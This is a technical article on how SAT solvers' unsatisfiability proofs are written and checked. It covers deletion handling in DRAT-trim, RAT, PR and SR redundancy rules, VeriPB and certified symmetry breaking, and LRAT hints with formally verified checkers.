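Even a well-written checker is slow if the proof records only the clauses the solver added. Solvers regularly delete many of their learned clauses, because keeping them all would soon make propagation very slow. Without a record of these deletions, the checker has to keep every clause, and towards the end of a long proof it propagates through a much larger formula than the solver ever did.

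The remedy is to record deletions too. In 2013 Marijn Heule, Warren Hunt and Nathan Wetzler extended RUP proofs with deletion lines, which begin with the letter d. If 1 stands for x and 2 for y, a minus sign for "not" and 0 for the end of a line, a proof for the four-clause formula could look like this:

```
1 0
d 1 2 0
d 1 -2 0
0
```

The first line adds (x). Clauses 1 and 2 both contain x and can't force anything once x is true, so the next two lines delete them. The last line adds the empty clause, which still passes the test because the test uses only (x) and clauses 3 and 4.

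The checker doesn't have to test deletions. Removing a clause removes a restriction, so it can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. If the solver deletes a clause that a later step depends on, the checker may reject the proof, but it won't accept an incorrect one.

With deletion, each propagation takes the checker about as much work as it takes the solver, but the checker still has to do more propagations. Heule and Biere point out that a solver keeps most of its guesses, and everything that follows from them, from one conflict to the next. Two clauses learned in succession may have no literal in common, and then the checker has to start the second test almost from the beginning.

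### Checking backward from the empty clause

Many of the clauses a solver learns turn out not to contribute to the final conflict. A checker can skip these by working backward from that conflict, a method Goldberg and Novikov already used.

The checker first reads the proof forward, adding and deleting clauses without testing them, until propagation alone produces a conflict. It marks the clauses that caused the conflict, then goes back through the proof one line at a time, undoing each addition and deletion. It tests an added clause only if the clause is marked, checking it against the clauses present at that point and marking those it used.

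Suppose the example had a fifth clause, (not x or z), and the proof added (y or z), then (x), then the empty clause. All three pass the RUP test. Reading forward, the checker reaches a conflict as soon as it has added (x). It then works backward:

- The conflict comes from (x) and clauses 3 and 4, so the checker marks these three.
- (x) has a mark, so the checker tests it. Assuming x false leads to a conflict through clauses 1 and 2, and the checker marks those as well.
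- (y or z) has no mark, so the checker skips it.

The marked additions and the empty clause form a trimmed proof, which here consists of (x) and the empty clause. The marked original clauses form an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formula's clauses that is unsatisfiable by itself. Here the core contains the first four clauses but not the fifth.

Goldberg and Novikov's checker tested between 34% and 94% of the learned clauses, depending on the formula, and skipped the rest. Heule and Biere report that with later solvers, checkers can skip more than half of the added clauses in most proofs.

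Cores are also useful in themselves, for example to show which requirements conflict when a formula describes a planning problem and has no solution. Zhang and Malik's checker, which also identified the clauses that a proof had used, reduced one planning formula from 122,412 clauses to 8,151. They then solved the smaller formula, extracted its core and repeated this up to thirty times, which left 1,364 clauses. So the first core was far from minimal, and the last one may not have been minimal either.

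Backward checking can miss a faulty step if the final conflict doesn't depend on it. The verdict on the formula is still right, but the solver's bug stays hidden. For debugging, Biere therefore recommends forward checking, which tests every added clause.

### DRAT-trim

The standard checker for clausal proofs is DRAT-trim, which works backward in this way. In *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, Heule (2016) lists four goals for the program and its format, DRAT. Proofs should be easy for solvers to write, compact enough to store, and efficient to check, and the format should express every technique that leading solvers use. To meet the last goal, DRAT also allows RAT steps, which add clauses that need not follow from the formula.

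DRAT proofs omit hints, which would make them faster to check but larger and harder to write. The checker therefore has to search for each conflict, using many of the same techniques as a fast solver. *Two Flavors of DRAT* (Rebola-Pardo and Biere, 2019) gives the checker's length as about 1,600 lines of C. This is much shorter than a solver, but much of the code is intricate data structures for fast propagation, which are hard to verify.

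DRAT-trim also tries to keep the core small by looking first at already marked clauses when it propagates, so that a conflict adds as few new marks as possible. In a sample run from the blog post *[SAT] UNSAT proofs* (2022), the core contained 8,499 of the 32,270 original clauses, and the proof needed 156,638 of its 244,611 added clauses.

Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. Heule's proof about the fifth Schur number took just over 14 years of processor time to find and 20.5 years to check. The problem concerns colouring whole numbers with five colours so that a, b and c never all have the same colour when a + b = c. Some proofs take much longer to check than to find, and the 2018 SAT Competition allowed for this by giving solvers 5,000 seconds and the checker 20,000.

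### Deletions that the checker ignores

The sample run also printed a warning that DRAT-trim had ignored the deletion of a unit clause. Here, a clause is unit if propagation has made exactly one of its literals true and all the others false. Such a clause may have forced its true literal, in which case the literal might no longer have to be true once the clause is deleted.

Deleting a clause that forced a literal is awkward for a checker that works backward. DRAT-trim keeps the forced literals on a stack in the order it found them, so on the way back it only has to take literals off the top. If a deletion removed the reason for a literal in the middle, the checker would have to find out which later literals depended on it and which of those still follow for another reason, then reverse all this on the way back. Heule decided that the program should ignore such deletions, arguing that deletion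 lines are meant to save time and these would slow the checker down.

By the written definition of DRAT, however, every deletion counts, and many solvers write deletions that they don't mean. In the four-clause example, suppose a solver has learned (x) and set x to true for good. It then tidies up by removing all clauses that are now true, including (x) itself, and records the deletions. Internally it still treats x as true. Leaving out the other deletions, the proof reads:

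```
1 0
d 1 0
0
```

If the checker carries out the deletion, only the original four clauses remain, so the empty clause fails the RUP test and the proof is invalid. DRAT-trim ignores the deletion and accepts the proof.

Rebola-Pardo and Biere showed that it is safe to accept an invalid proof that becomes valid when the checker ignores some lines. The checker is in effect checking the proof without those lines, and if that proof is correct, the formula is unsatisfiable. Conversely, DRAT-trim rejects some proofs that are valid by the definition, because the validity of a RAT step can depend on a clause being absent.

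In *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking*, Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe built the first checker that carries out all deletions, to find out how often the difference mattered. They ran four solvers on eleven formulas, and their checker agreed with DRAT-trim on only 18 of the 44 proofs. None of the proofs on which the checkers disagreed contained a RAT step, so the unintended deletions were the likely cause.

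A larger experiment confirmed this. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo (2020), in *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken*, ran solvers from the 2018 SAT Competition on formulas from the same competition and obtained 3,605 proofs. About three quarters of these (2,762) were invalid by the written definition. To guard against a bug in their new checker, they had it write a certificate for every rejection. The certificate gives an assignment at which propagation stops without a conflict, which shows that the step fails the test. A separate program confirmed all 2,762 rejections.

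They traced the problem to a patch that had added proof output to MiniSat, the solver on which 30 of the competition's 36 entrants were based. A small change to the code prevents the unwanted deletions, and the resulting proofs are valid under both readings. Their checker was slightly faster than DRAT-trim overall, and carrying out the deletions at most doubled its running time on the proofs it accepted. This weakens the speed argument for ignoring deletions, although ignoring them still has the advantage of simpler code.

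None of this casts doubt on the competition's "unsatisfiable" verdicts, but it makes the proofs harder to use for anything other than checking with DRAT-trim, because a program that reads a proof has to run unit propagation just to know which clauses are present at a given line. A new checker written from the published definition alone would have rejected most of the proofs from 2018.

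## Proof steps that do not follow from the formula

Every clause in a RUP proof follows from the formula, so any assignment that satisfies the formula also satisfies the clause. Modern solvers also add clauses that rule out some solutions. This is safe as long as a satisfiable formula keeps at least one solution. If the formula with the added clauses is unsatisfiable, the original was too.

Preprocessing gives the simplest example. The formula (x or y) has three solutions. x never appears negated, so making it true can't falsify any clause, and a solver may therefore add the clause (x). This removes the solution in which x is false and y is true, but the other two remain.

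Solvers also define new variables. Take these six clauses:

(x or a), (x or b), (x or c), (y or a), (y or b), (y or c)

With a new variable z that stands for "x and y", five clauses are enough:

(z or a), (z or b), (z or c), (not z or x), (not z or y)

With a hundred variables in place of a, b and c, this technique, called bounded variable addition, would reduce 200 clauses to 102. Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues (2026) credit it, along with other simplifications, for a solver's success in the main track of the SAT Competition.

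Symmetry breaking removes solutions that differ from a remaining solution only by a relabelling. In a map-colouring problem, swapping red and green throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so the solver can fix the colour of one region in advance.

Strictly speaking, every clause follows from an unsatisfiable formula, because the formula has no solution that could violate the clause. But nobody knows that the formula is unsatisfiable until the proof is complete, so no rule may turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one.

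### Pigeonhole formulas

Some simple facts have no short proof without such steps. A pigeonhole formula describes placing n + 1 pigeons in n holes with no two in the same hole, which is plainly impossible. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with n. Clause learning is a form of resolution, so a solver that only learns clauses can't refute large pigeonhole formulas in reasonable time, however well it guesses the values of variables.

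RUP proofs have the same problem, because each RUP step expands into a chain of resolution steps that uses each variable at most once. A short RUP proof would therefore give a fairly short resolution proof. But Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that pigeonhole formulas have short proofs if the proof may define new variables. In *A theory of satisfiability-preserving proofs in SAT solving*, Rebola-Pardo and Suda explain that solvers briefly leave the resolution system when they break symmetries or add variables, which can potentially make them exponentially faster.

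### The RAT test

DRAT proofs express these techniques through a second test, resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT). Let C be a clause, p one of its literals and F the current formula. C is RAT on p if, for every clause D in F that contains the negation of p, setting all literals of C and all other literals of D to false and then propagating in F leads to a conflict.

The definition of z as "x and y" consists of three clauses. Suppose z doesn't occur in the formula yet, and the solver adds them in this order:

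| Clause to add | p | Clauses with the negation of p | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (z or not x or not y) | z | none | nothing to test |
| (not z or x) | not z | (z or not x or not y) | x must be both false and true: conflict |
| (not z or y) | not z | (z or not x or not y) | y must be both false and true: conflict |

All three pass, but the first doesn't follow from the formula. If x and y are true in some solution, z could be false, and the new clause excludes that case.

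The test is safe in general because any assignment that satisfies F but not C can be changed to satisfy both by making p true. Before the change, all literals of C are false, including p. Making p true makes C true, and the only clauses that could become false are those that contain the negation of p. For each such clause D, the conflict in the test shows that its other literals can't all be false while C is false. So D has another true literal, which stays true when p changes.

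A RUP step needs one round of propagation, whereas a RAT step may need one for every clause that contains the negation of p. But Heule and Biere point out in *Compositional Propositional Proofs* that adding and removing RAT clauses can express practically all the techniques of modern clause-learning solvers, though some, such as symmetry breaking, require a complex construction.

### Merging proofs and extracting interpolants

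An implied clause remains implied when other clauses are added to the formula, but a RAT clause can lose its justification. Suppose two solvers work in parallel on the same formula, and the variable z does not appear in it. One solver adds (z) and the other adds (not z). Each step is valid by itself, because no clause in that solver's copy of the formula contains the opposite literal. Adding both clauses makes the formula unsatisfiable, even if it originally had solutions.

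Parallel solvers that exchange learned clauses therefore have to be careful about which clauses they share. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Parallel SAT Solver Portfolios with Clause Sharing and Inprocessing* (Philipp, 2016) describes how the solver Plingeling handles this. Each of its component solvers marks the literals on which it has made a RAT step, and the components share only clauses without marked literals. This keeps the answer correct, but it doesn't make the components' proofs compatible, so they can't simply be combined into one DRAT proof. Philipp proposes a format in which each line includes the number of the component that made the step, so that the checker can keep a separate formula for each component.

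Merging is easier if the solvers use only RUP steps. Heule and Biere join two such proofs by writing one after the other, with a copy of the original formula in front in case the first proof deletes clauses that the second needs. A newer format, PalRUP, lets parallel solvers that share clauses write their proofs in parallel, and the proofs can also be checked in parallel, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a conference report by a research group in Karlsruhe.

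RAT steps also cause problems for model checkers that extract interpolants from proofs. Suppose one part of an unsatisfiable formula describes the first steps of a system and the rest describes how it later reaches a bad state. An interpolant is a formula over the variables common to both parts that follows from the first part and contradicts the second. The usual algorithms build the interpolant clause by clause through the proof and rely on every clause being implied, which a RAT clause need not be.

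*RAT Elimination* (Rebola-Pardo and Weissenbacher, 2020) gives a method for converting DRAT proofs into RUP proofs. The method starts from the last RAT clause, C, and rearranges the rest of the proof until it uses C only in immediate resolutions on its pivot literal p with clauses that were present when the solver added C. The RAT test already checked the results of these resolutions, so they pass the RUP test and can replace C. Repeating this removes every RAT step. The proof may grow a great deal, and for pigeonhole formulas it has to, because Haken's lower bound on the size of resolution proofs applies to the result.

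### Larger repairs

A RAT step repairs an assignment by changing one variable. Propagation redundancy (PR), which Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere introduced in 2017, lets the repair set several variables. The solver writes the repair into the proof as a witness so that the checker doesn't have to find one, which can be as hard as solving a formula. The witness must make the new clause C true. For each clause of F that the witness doesn't make true, the checker removes the literals that the witness makes false and checks that what remains follows by propagation from F and the negation of C.

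In a pigeonhole formula, for example, the solver can exclude all placements with pigeon 1 in hole 2 and pigeon 2 in hole 1. The witness swaps the two pigeons by setting four variables. Every other pigeon was already barred from both holes, so the repaired placement violates no constraint. Steps like this give short pigeonhole proofs without new variables.

Substitution redundancy (SR) goes further, because its witness can also replace one variable by another. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) uses it to show that pigeon 1 need not go into hole 1. If pigeon 1 is in hole 1, the witness swaps the contents of holes 1 and 2. The formula allows a pigeon to be in both holes, so the swap alone could leave pigeon 1 in hole 1. The witness therefore also explicitly takes pigeon 1 out of hole 1 and puts it in hole 2. With five pigeons and four holes, repeating such steps confines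 pigeon 1 to the last hole, pigeon 2 to the last two and pigeon 3 to the last three.

SR proofs can be considerably shorter than the known PR proofs. *Verified Substitution Redundancy Checking* (2024) gives SR proofs of three problems, each proportional in size to the number of variables, and no PR proofs of that size are known. *Even Shorter Proofs Without New Variables* (Rebola-Pardo, 2023) generalises the SR rule again and shortens the pigeonhole proof further.

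### Proofs with inequalities

VeriPB uses linear inequalities instead of clauses. Each variable has the value 0 or 1, and "not y" is written as 1 − y, so the clause (x or not y or z) becomes x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1. A single inequality can also express a condition that would take many clauses, such as "at most one of these hundred variables is true".

VeriPB derives new inequalities with the rules of a system called cutting planes:

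- x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 hold for every variable x.
- The proof may add two inequalities or multiply one by a positive whole number.
- It may divide an inequality by a positive whole number and round up. For example, 2x + 2y ≥ 1 gives x + y ≥ 1, because x + y is a whole number and can't be one half.
- It may reduce a coefficient that is larger than necessary. In 3x + y ≥ 2, the 3 can become a 2.

Three pigeons and two holes are enough to show how this helps. Call the pigeons a, b and c, and let a1 be 1 if pigeon a is in hole 1. Each pigeon needs a hole:

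a1 + a2 ≥ 1, b1 + b2 ≥ 1, c1 + c2 ≥ 1

Adding these gives a1 + a2 + b1 + b2 + c1 + c2 ≥ 3. No two pigeons may share hole 1:

a1 + b1 ≤ 1, a1 + c1 ≤ 1, b1 + c1 ≤ 1

Their sum is 2a1 + 2b1 + 2c1 ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives a1 + b1 + c1 ≤ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it is at most 1. The same steps for hole 2 give a2 + b2 + c2 ≤ 1. So all six variables add up to at most 2, but they must also add up to at least 3, which is a contradiction.

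The proof needs rounding because, without it, setting all six variables to one half would satisfy every inequality. For more pigeons, the proof builds up the limit for each hole one pigeon at a time, and the number of additions grows only in proportion to the number of clauses in the formula.

Cutting planes derive only inequalities that follow from the formula, so VeriPB also needs a rule for steps that don't. This rule, redundance-based strengthening, works much like SR: the solver supplies a witness, and the proof must show that the repaired assignment satisfies everything so far as well as the new inequality. If x3 stands for z and x1 and x2 for x and y, the definition of z takes two lines:

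```
red +1 x3 +1 ~x1 +1 ~x2 >= 1 : x3 -> 1;
red +2 ~x3 +1 x1 +1 x2 >= 2 : x3 -> 0;
```

The sign ~ means "not", and the witness follows the colon. The second inequality is equivalent to two clauses, because it allows x3 to be 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 1.

Parity reasoning, which is hard to express efficiently in DRAT, also fits this format. With a new variable u, "an odd number of x, y and z are true" becomes x + y + z = 2u + 1, and Gaussian elimination consists largely of adding such equations. However, Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* that there is no real reason to use VeriPB for a solver whose reasoning DRAT captures efficiently.

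### Breaking several symmetries

Symmetry breaking usually keeps whichever of several equivalent solutions comes first in a fixed order. For example, if x, y and z are interchangeable in a formula, an assignment to them can be read as a binary number, so that x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 becomes 110, or 6. The solver can add the condition that swapping x and y must not make the number smaller, which means x ≤ y. The same condition for y and z gives y ≤ z. These conditions are called lex-leader constraints.

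The first constraint, x ≤ y, is easy to justify because swapping x and y repairs any solution that violates it. The second, y ≤ z, is harder. The solution 110 satisfies x ≤ y but violates y ≤ z, and swapping y and z gives 101, which violates x ≤ y. Redundance-based strengthening doesn't accept this repair because it breaks the earlier constraint.

DRAT has the same difficulty. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2025) notes that RAT steps can justify breaking a single symmetry, but that outside special cases nobody knows how to justify breaking further symmetries in DRAT, or whether it is possible.

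In 2023, Bart Bogaerts and colleagues found a general solution called dominance-based strengthening. Under this rule, the repaired assignment only has to satisfy the original formula and come strictly earlier in the order. It may violate constraints that the solver added earlier. In the example, the step from 110 to 101 is valid because it lowers the number from 6 to 5. Swapping x and y then gives 011, or 3, which satisfies both constraints. Each repair makes the number smaller, so the process has to stop, and it can stop only at an assignment that satisfies every constraint.

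### What certified symmetry breaking costs

The 2023 method writes the order as a single inequality with coefficients 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For n variables, the inequality takes at least n² bits. With 10,000 variables, that is about 12 megabytes, and the checker has to calculate with numbers thousands of digits long.

The 2025 method replaces the large coefficients with auxiliary variables that record whether two assignments agree up to a given position, so the description of the order grows linearly with the number of variables, n. For a symmetry that moves k variables, the time to write the proof falls from O(nk) to O(k), and the time to check it falls from O(n² + nk²) to O(n).

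The researchers tested both methods on 982 formulas from the SAT competitions of 2020 to 2024 in which the symmetry breaker satsuma had found at least one symmetry. Satsuma had 1,000 seconds per formula and each checker had 10,000:

| Formulas, out of 982 | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| Satsuma finished the proof | 930 | 982 |
| VeriPB accepted it | 806 | 893 |
| CakePB, a formally verified checker, accepted it | 732 | 799 |

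The new method was often several orders of magnitude faster, but the verified checker couldn't finish almost one in five proofs within the time and memory limits. The proofs also covered only the symmetry breaking, not the search that follows.

*Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* avoids the dominance rule altogether. Its techniques add only unit clauses, each with a short SR proof. The solver's own DRAT proof can then follow in the same file, and a checker can test the whole against the original formula. The experiments compared average running times in seconds for the SAT solver CaDiCaL, including preprocessing:

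| | 386 formulas from the 2025 competition | 137 highly symmetric formulas |
|---|---|---|
| No symmetry breaking | 1,883 | 3,139 |
| Unit clauses with SR proofs | 1,694 | 1,250 |
| Lex-leader constraints | 1,594 | 1,487 |

The simpler rule lost part of the speed-up on the competition formulas but did better on the symmetric ones. Checking the SR proofs took little time, averaging 16 seconds for the competition formulas and 9 seconds for the symmetric ones.

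A later version of satsuma repeatedly adds clauses with one or two literals, simplifies the formula and looks for new symmetries. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) report in *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* that this improved CaDiCaL's score by 22% on the 2025 competition formulas and by 12% on a larger collection from earlier years. The score is an average running time that counts each unsolved formula as twice the time limit.

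The winner of the 2026 competition's Main track, satsuma-iter+kissat, combines satsuma with the solver Kissat. It very probably wrote its proofs in VeriPB's format, although the announcement of the results doesn't name a format. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* let entrants choose from three checkers: DPR, which handles PR witnesses, GRAT, which handles DRAT proofs, and VeriPB. Of these, only VeriPB accepts witnesses that exchange variables, which satsuma's published techniques rely on.

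### Shorter proofs, more complicated checkers

Each extension of the rules adds to what a checker must implement correctly. A checker for RUP proofs needs little more than unit propagation. RAT adds a search through the clauses that contain a given literal, and SR adds substitutions. VeriPB also needs arithmetic on very large numbers. For its dominance rule, it must distinguish the original constraints from the derived ones and check a proof that the given relation is an order.

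The conditions on the rules can also be subtle. The 2025 method is safe only if the auxiliary variables appear nowhere outside the order. Its developers had to extend CakePB's machine-checked correctness proof to cover the new rules before they could claim the same guarantee.

One reason to accept this complexity in a shared checker is that separate proof formats would each need their own correctness argument. VeriPB's website lists twelve tools that can write its proofs, and most of them solve optimisation and other search problems for which clauses are poorly suited. Users of a SAT solver that never uses these features can keep a simpler checker.

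It is still not known how strong a proof system symmetry breaking needs. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* suggests Ramsey problems as a test. In these problems, one colours the lines between points and tries to avoid large groups of points joined by lines of a single colour. For 18 points and groups of four in either colour, a very short SR proof shows that such groups cannot be avoided. For 23 points, with groups of three in one colour and seven in the other, lex-leader constraints make the problem solvable within minutes, but it is unknown whether SR can match this.

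## Hints and formally verified proof checkers

DRAT-trim is far shorter than a solver, but it is still unverified C code and can have bugs too. Another unverified program that checked its output could also have bugs. The solution is to end the chain with a checker that somebody has proved correct in a proof assistant.

Verified checkers for RUP and DRAT proofs existed before 2017, but Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, considered them too slow for practical use. To test one clause by propagation, a checker may have to find thousands of clauses that force a literal, and the data structures that make this search fast are hard to verify. The paper's LRAT format avoids this search by storing its result in the proof.

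### How hints work

In LRAT, every clause has a number, and each added clause comes with hints, which are the numbers of the clauses that the checker needs, in the order in which it needs them. The four-clause formula's own clauses have the numbers 1 to 4. With 1 for x and 2 for y, two lines refute it:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, (x), with hints 1 and 2, and the second adds the empty clause with hints 5, 3 and 4. These are the two steps of the earlier RUP proof. In each line, the last hint is the clause where the conflict appears, and the hints before it are the clauses that force a literal.

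Each hint identifies a clause, so the checker never has to search for a useful one. It counts the literals in that clause that are not already false. If there is one, it makes that literal true. If there are none, it accepts the new clause, and if there are two or more, it rejects the proof.

RAT steps need a little more. Suppose a proof for the same formula began with the earlier definition of z as "x and y", with 3 for z:

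```
5 3 -1 -2 0 0
6 -3 1 0 -5 0
7 -3 2 0 -5 0
```

The first literal in each line is the pivot. Line 5 needs no hints because no clause contains "not z" yet. In line 6, the hint −5 means that clause 5 contains z, the negation of the pivot. Ordinary hints leading to a conflict would usually follow, but none are needed here because clauses 5 and 6 also contain x with opposite signs, which is already a conflict. The checker still has to go through the formula to confirm that the hints cover every clause containing z.

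All the loops in this procedure run over lists of known length, so it obviously terminates, and its correctness proof is short enough to carry out in a proof assistant. According to *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025), the hints make proofs larger but often make checking ten or more times faster.

### Why nobody has to trust the elaborator

Most solvers write DRAT, so another program has to add the hints, a step called elaboration. In the usual pipeline, DRAT-trim reads the solver's proof, finds the conflicts, drops the clauses the proof doesn't need and writes the rest as LRAT. The verified checker then reads the LRAT proof and the original formula.

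The elaborator performs nearly all the difficult computation, but it does not have to be trusted. The verified checker is proved to accept a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable, regardless of where the certificate came from. If the elaborator writes bad hints, the checker rejects them. The verdict is still right if the elaborator turns an incorrect DRAT proof into a correct LRAT proof.

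This happened in experiments by Cruz-Filipe and colleagues. DRAT-trim produced LRAT proofs for 225 formulas, and a verified checker rejected 11 of the proofs. The researchers inspected the smallest of these by hand and confirmed that they were invalid. The bug left the user without a certificate but could not produce a false verdict.

### What "verified" covers

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two verified checkers, one in the proof assistant Coq and one in ACL2. The ACL2 checker processed 207 megabytes of proof per minute on average, compared with 3 for the Coq checker. The program extracted from Coq used purely functional data structures, without arrays that give direct access to elements. The ACL2 checker used hash tables and data that it could change in place, so its developers also had to prove these optimisations correct.

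GRAT takes the same two-step approach with its own format. An unverified program, gratgen, adds the hints, and a verified one, gratchk, checks them. Lammich, in *GRAT*, lists what a user still has to trust, including the Isabelle proof assistant, its translation into the programming language Standard ML, the compiler for that language and the code that reads the formula. Other checkers have moved this boundary closer to the machine:

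| Checker | Proof format | What the correctness proof covers | What remains trusted besides the proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coq checker | LRAT | the program in Coq | translation to OCaml, compiler, file reader |
| ACL2 checker | LRAT | the program in ACL2's form of Lisp | Lisp system, file reader |
| gratchk | GRAT | the program in Isabelle | translation to Standard ML, compiler, file reader |
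| lrat_isa | LRAT, RUP steps only | intermediate code for the LLVM compiler, including the formula reader | LLVM, a small C program |
| cake_lpr | LRAT and PR | machine code | a thin C wrapper |
| CakePB | VeriPB | machine code | a thin C wrapper |

If the file reader misreads a file, the checker receives the wrong formula. Lammich, in *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*, wrote a grammar for DIMACS, the standard text format for formulas, and proved that lrat_isa reads files according to it. The corresponding result for cake_lpr is weaker, showing only that its reader correctly recovers formulas written by its own printing function. But cake_lpr's guarantee is stronger in another respect, because its proof reaches the machine code, whereas a bug in the LLVM compiler could still make lrat_isa behave incorrectly.

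Lammich also compared their speed on 151 LRAT proofs of formulas from the 2022 SAT Competition:

| Checker | Verified? | Proofs accepted | Computing time relative to lrat_isa |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | yes | 151 | 1 |
| lrat-trim | no | 151 | 1.2 |
| lrat-check | no | 150 | 3.6 |
| gratchk | yes | 147 | 9.2 |
| cake_lpr | yes | 138 | 16.7 |
| ACL2 checker | yes | 57 of 66 tried | 105 |

A formally verified proof checker doesn't have to be slow. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports independent measurements on a 276-megabyte proof: Lammich's verified checker, lrat_isa, took 0.7 seconds of processor time, compared with 2.8 for lrat-check and 8.3 for cake_lpr. Developing lrat_isa didn't take enormous effort either. Lammich spent about 40 hours on C++ prototypes and another 200 on the verified program.

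Part of the reason is that lrat_isa accepts only RUP steps, which were enough for nearly all the top solvers in the competitions before 2024. Satsuma's symmetry breaking needs VeriPB's richer format and therefore a more complicated checker.

### Letting the solver write the hints

With a fast verified checker, elaboration becomes the slow part. The elaborator has to recompute how each clause follows, although the solver had this information when it learned the clause.

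Baek and colleagues' FRAT format lets a solver write hints where that is easy and leave the rest to the elaborator. This suits a solver like CaDiCaL, which can add a clause at more than 30 places in its code but adds most clauses at only a few of them. Hints at the three or four places that add the most clauses reduced elaboration time by over 70%. With hints at about a third of the places, the median elaboration time on 96 formulas was 84% lower than with DRAT-trim, and the solver ran about 6% slower.

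A FRAT proof also ends with a list of the clauses still present, so the elaborator can read the proof backward from disk without loading all of it. The elaborator's median peak memory was about 5% of DRAT-trim's, and most of this saving remained when the researchers deleted all the hints.

Partial hints can still leave a lot of searching to do. In *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) report that the FRAT elaborator took almost ten hours to convert a 400-megabyte proof for a formula from Amazon Web Services. They changed CaDiCaL to write complete LRAT proofs itself.

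Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had expected direct output to take too much time and memory and to require complicated code, but it turned out to be manageable. The work took about two months, and the solver was only about 5% slower than when it wrote DRAT.

A solver can produce the hints for an ordinary learned clause with almost no extra work. It records the clauses it visits while tracing the conflict back and lists their numbers in reverse order. For the clause (x), it visits clause 2 and then clause 1, so the hints are "1 2".

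Some simplifications take more work. Suppose a formula contains these clauses:

(not a or b), (not b or c), (not c or a)

The variables a, b and c must then have the same value, so the solver can replace b and c by a everywhere. In DRAT it only writes out the changed clauses, but in LRAT it also has to justify each one. For example, to change (b or d) into (a or d), it lists the third clause, which makes c false when a is false, then the second, which makes b false, and finally (b or d), which is false when d is false too.

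Pollitt and colleagues also wrote lrat-trim, which follows the hints back from the empty clause and removes every clause it doesn't reach. It often made proofs two to three times smaller, and in extreme cases it removed 99% of a proof. They then compared three complete pipelines on 127 unsatisfiable formulas from the 2022 competition, each ending with cake_lpr:

| Solver's output | Average extra time compared with solving alone |
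|---|---|
| DRAT | 180% |
| FRAT | 125% |
| LRAT | 30% |

Getting a verified answer used to take nearly three times as long as solving the formula alone. When the solver wrote LRAT proofs directly, it took less than a third longer than solving alone.

### Checking while the solver runs

A checker can read LRAT lines as soon as the solver writes them, so nobody has to store the proof. Lammich connected lrat_isa to CaDiCaL this way. The verified answer arrived on average 10% later than when CaDiCaL ran without producing a proof, and the checker needed 6% as much computing time and 80% as much memory as the solver. With cake_lpr, the delay was 43%. cake_lpr also failed on 13 formulas, six times for lack of memory and six times most likely because it reads DIMACS files more strictly.

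A 10% overhead is hardly an argument against checking every answer from this kind of solver. The remaining obstacles are that each new technique requires programming work and that some techniques need more than RUP steps.

Mathematicians' largest SAT computations also benefit from hints and verified checkers. Heule and Scheucher's *Happy Ending* (2024) used CaDiCaL's LRAT output and cake_lpr to show that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the others inside.

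### Many solvers at once

Mallob, a distributed solver developed in Karlsruhe, runs many sequential solvers on up to thousands of processor cores and passes useful learned clauses between them. One sequential solver's proof is incomplete by itself, because its hints can refer to clauses that another solver learned on a different machine.

One option is to merge all the solvers' records into a single LRAT proof, which requires hints for every step. When researchers first did this for Mallob, they had only the FRAT version of CaDiCaL, and Pollitt and colleagues note that the researchers had to switch off most of its simplifications during the search. A single checker also has to process the output of hundreds of cores.

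In 2024 Dominik Schreiber introduced real-time checking for Mallob, which needs no merged proof. Each solver has its own checker, which checks the solver's LRAT output as it is produced. When a checker confirms a clause, it adds a cryptographic signature, and checkers on other machines accept the clause only if the signature is valid. The answer is "unsatisfiable" once any checker has confirmed the empty clause. Schreiber's checkers were not formally verified, so their code is part of the trusted base, as are the signatures.

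SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026) announces an extension to incremental solving, in which a program sends a solver a series of related queries and adds clauses between them. A model checker does this when it searches for a path to a bad state with one step, then two, and so on. In a distributed run, some solvers may be working with newer clauses or different temporary assumptions than others, so a clause that one solver can safely use might be wrong for another. The new method lets these solvers exchange clauses safely. On up to 1,216 cores, checking added about 33% overhead to solving.

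SAtRes reports that the checked version of Mallob performed much worse than the unchecked one in the 2026 SAT Competition. The checked version ran the solver CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from checking.

Real-time checking also leaves no proof for an auditor to examine later, so she would have to repeat the whole computation or rely on someone else's word that the checkers accepted it. Users who need to keep the proof can instead use PalRUP, the format for writing and checking proofs in parallel. If the owner wants to keep the proof secret, a zero-knowledge protocol can convince an outsider that it exists without revealing its steps. The protocol in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) certified about 62% more formulas than an earlier protocol on benchmarks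 from 2002.

### From a verdict to a theorem

Even a verified checker outputs only a verdict, but using the result inside a larger formal proof requires a theorem in a proof assistant. For the hexagon result, an earlier project reran the solvers, checked the proofs with cake_lpr and added its verdicts to the proof assistant Lean as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof.

Szeider's tool lrat-catcher checks LRAT proofs inside Lean, using the LRAT checker that comes with Lean and is verified in it. The tool runs this checker as compiled code on the stream of proof lines, one block at a time. If the run succeeds, Lean records as an axiom that this particular computation returned "true". This axiom and a general theorem about the checker together prove that the formula is unsatisfiable.

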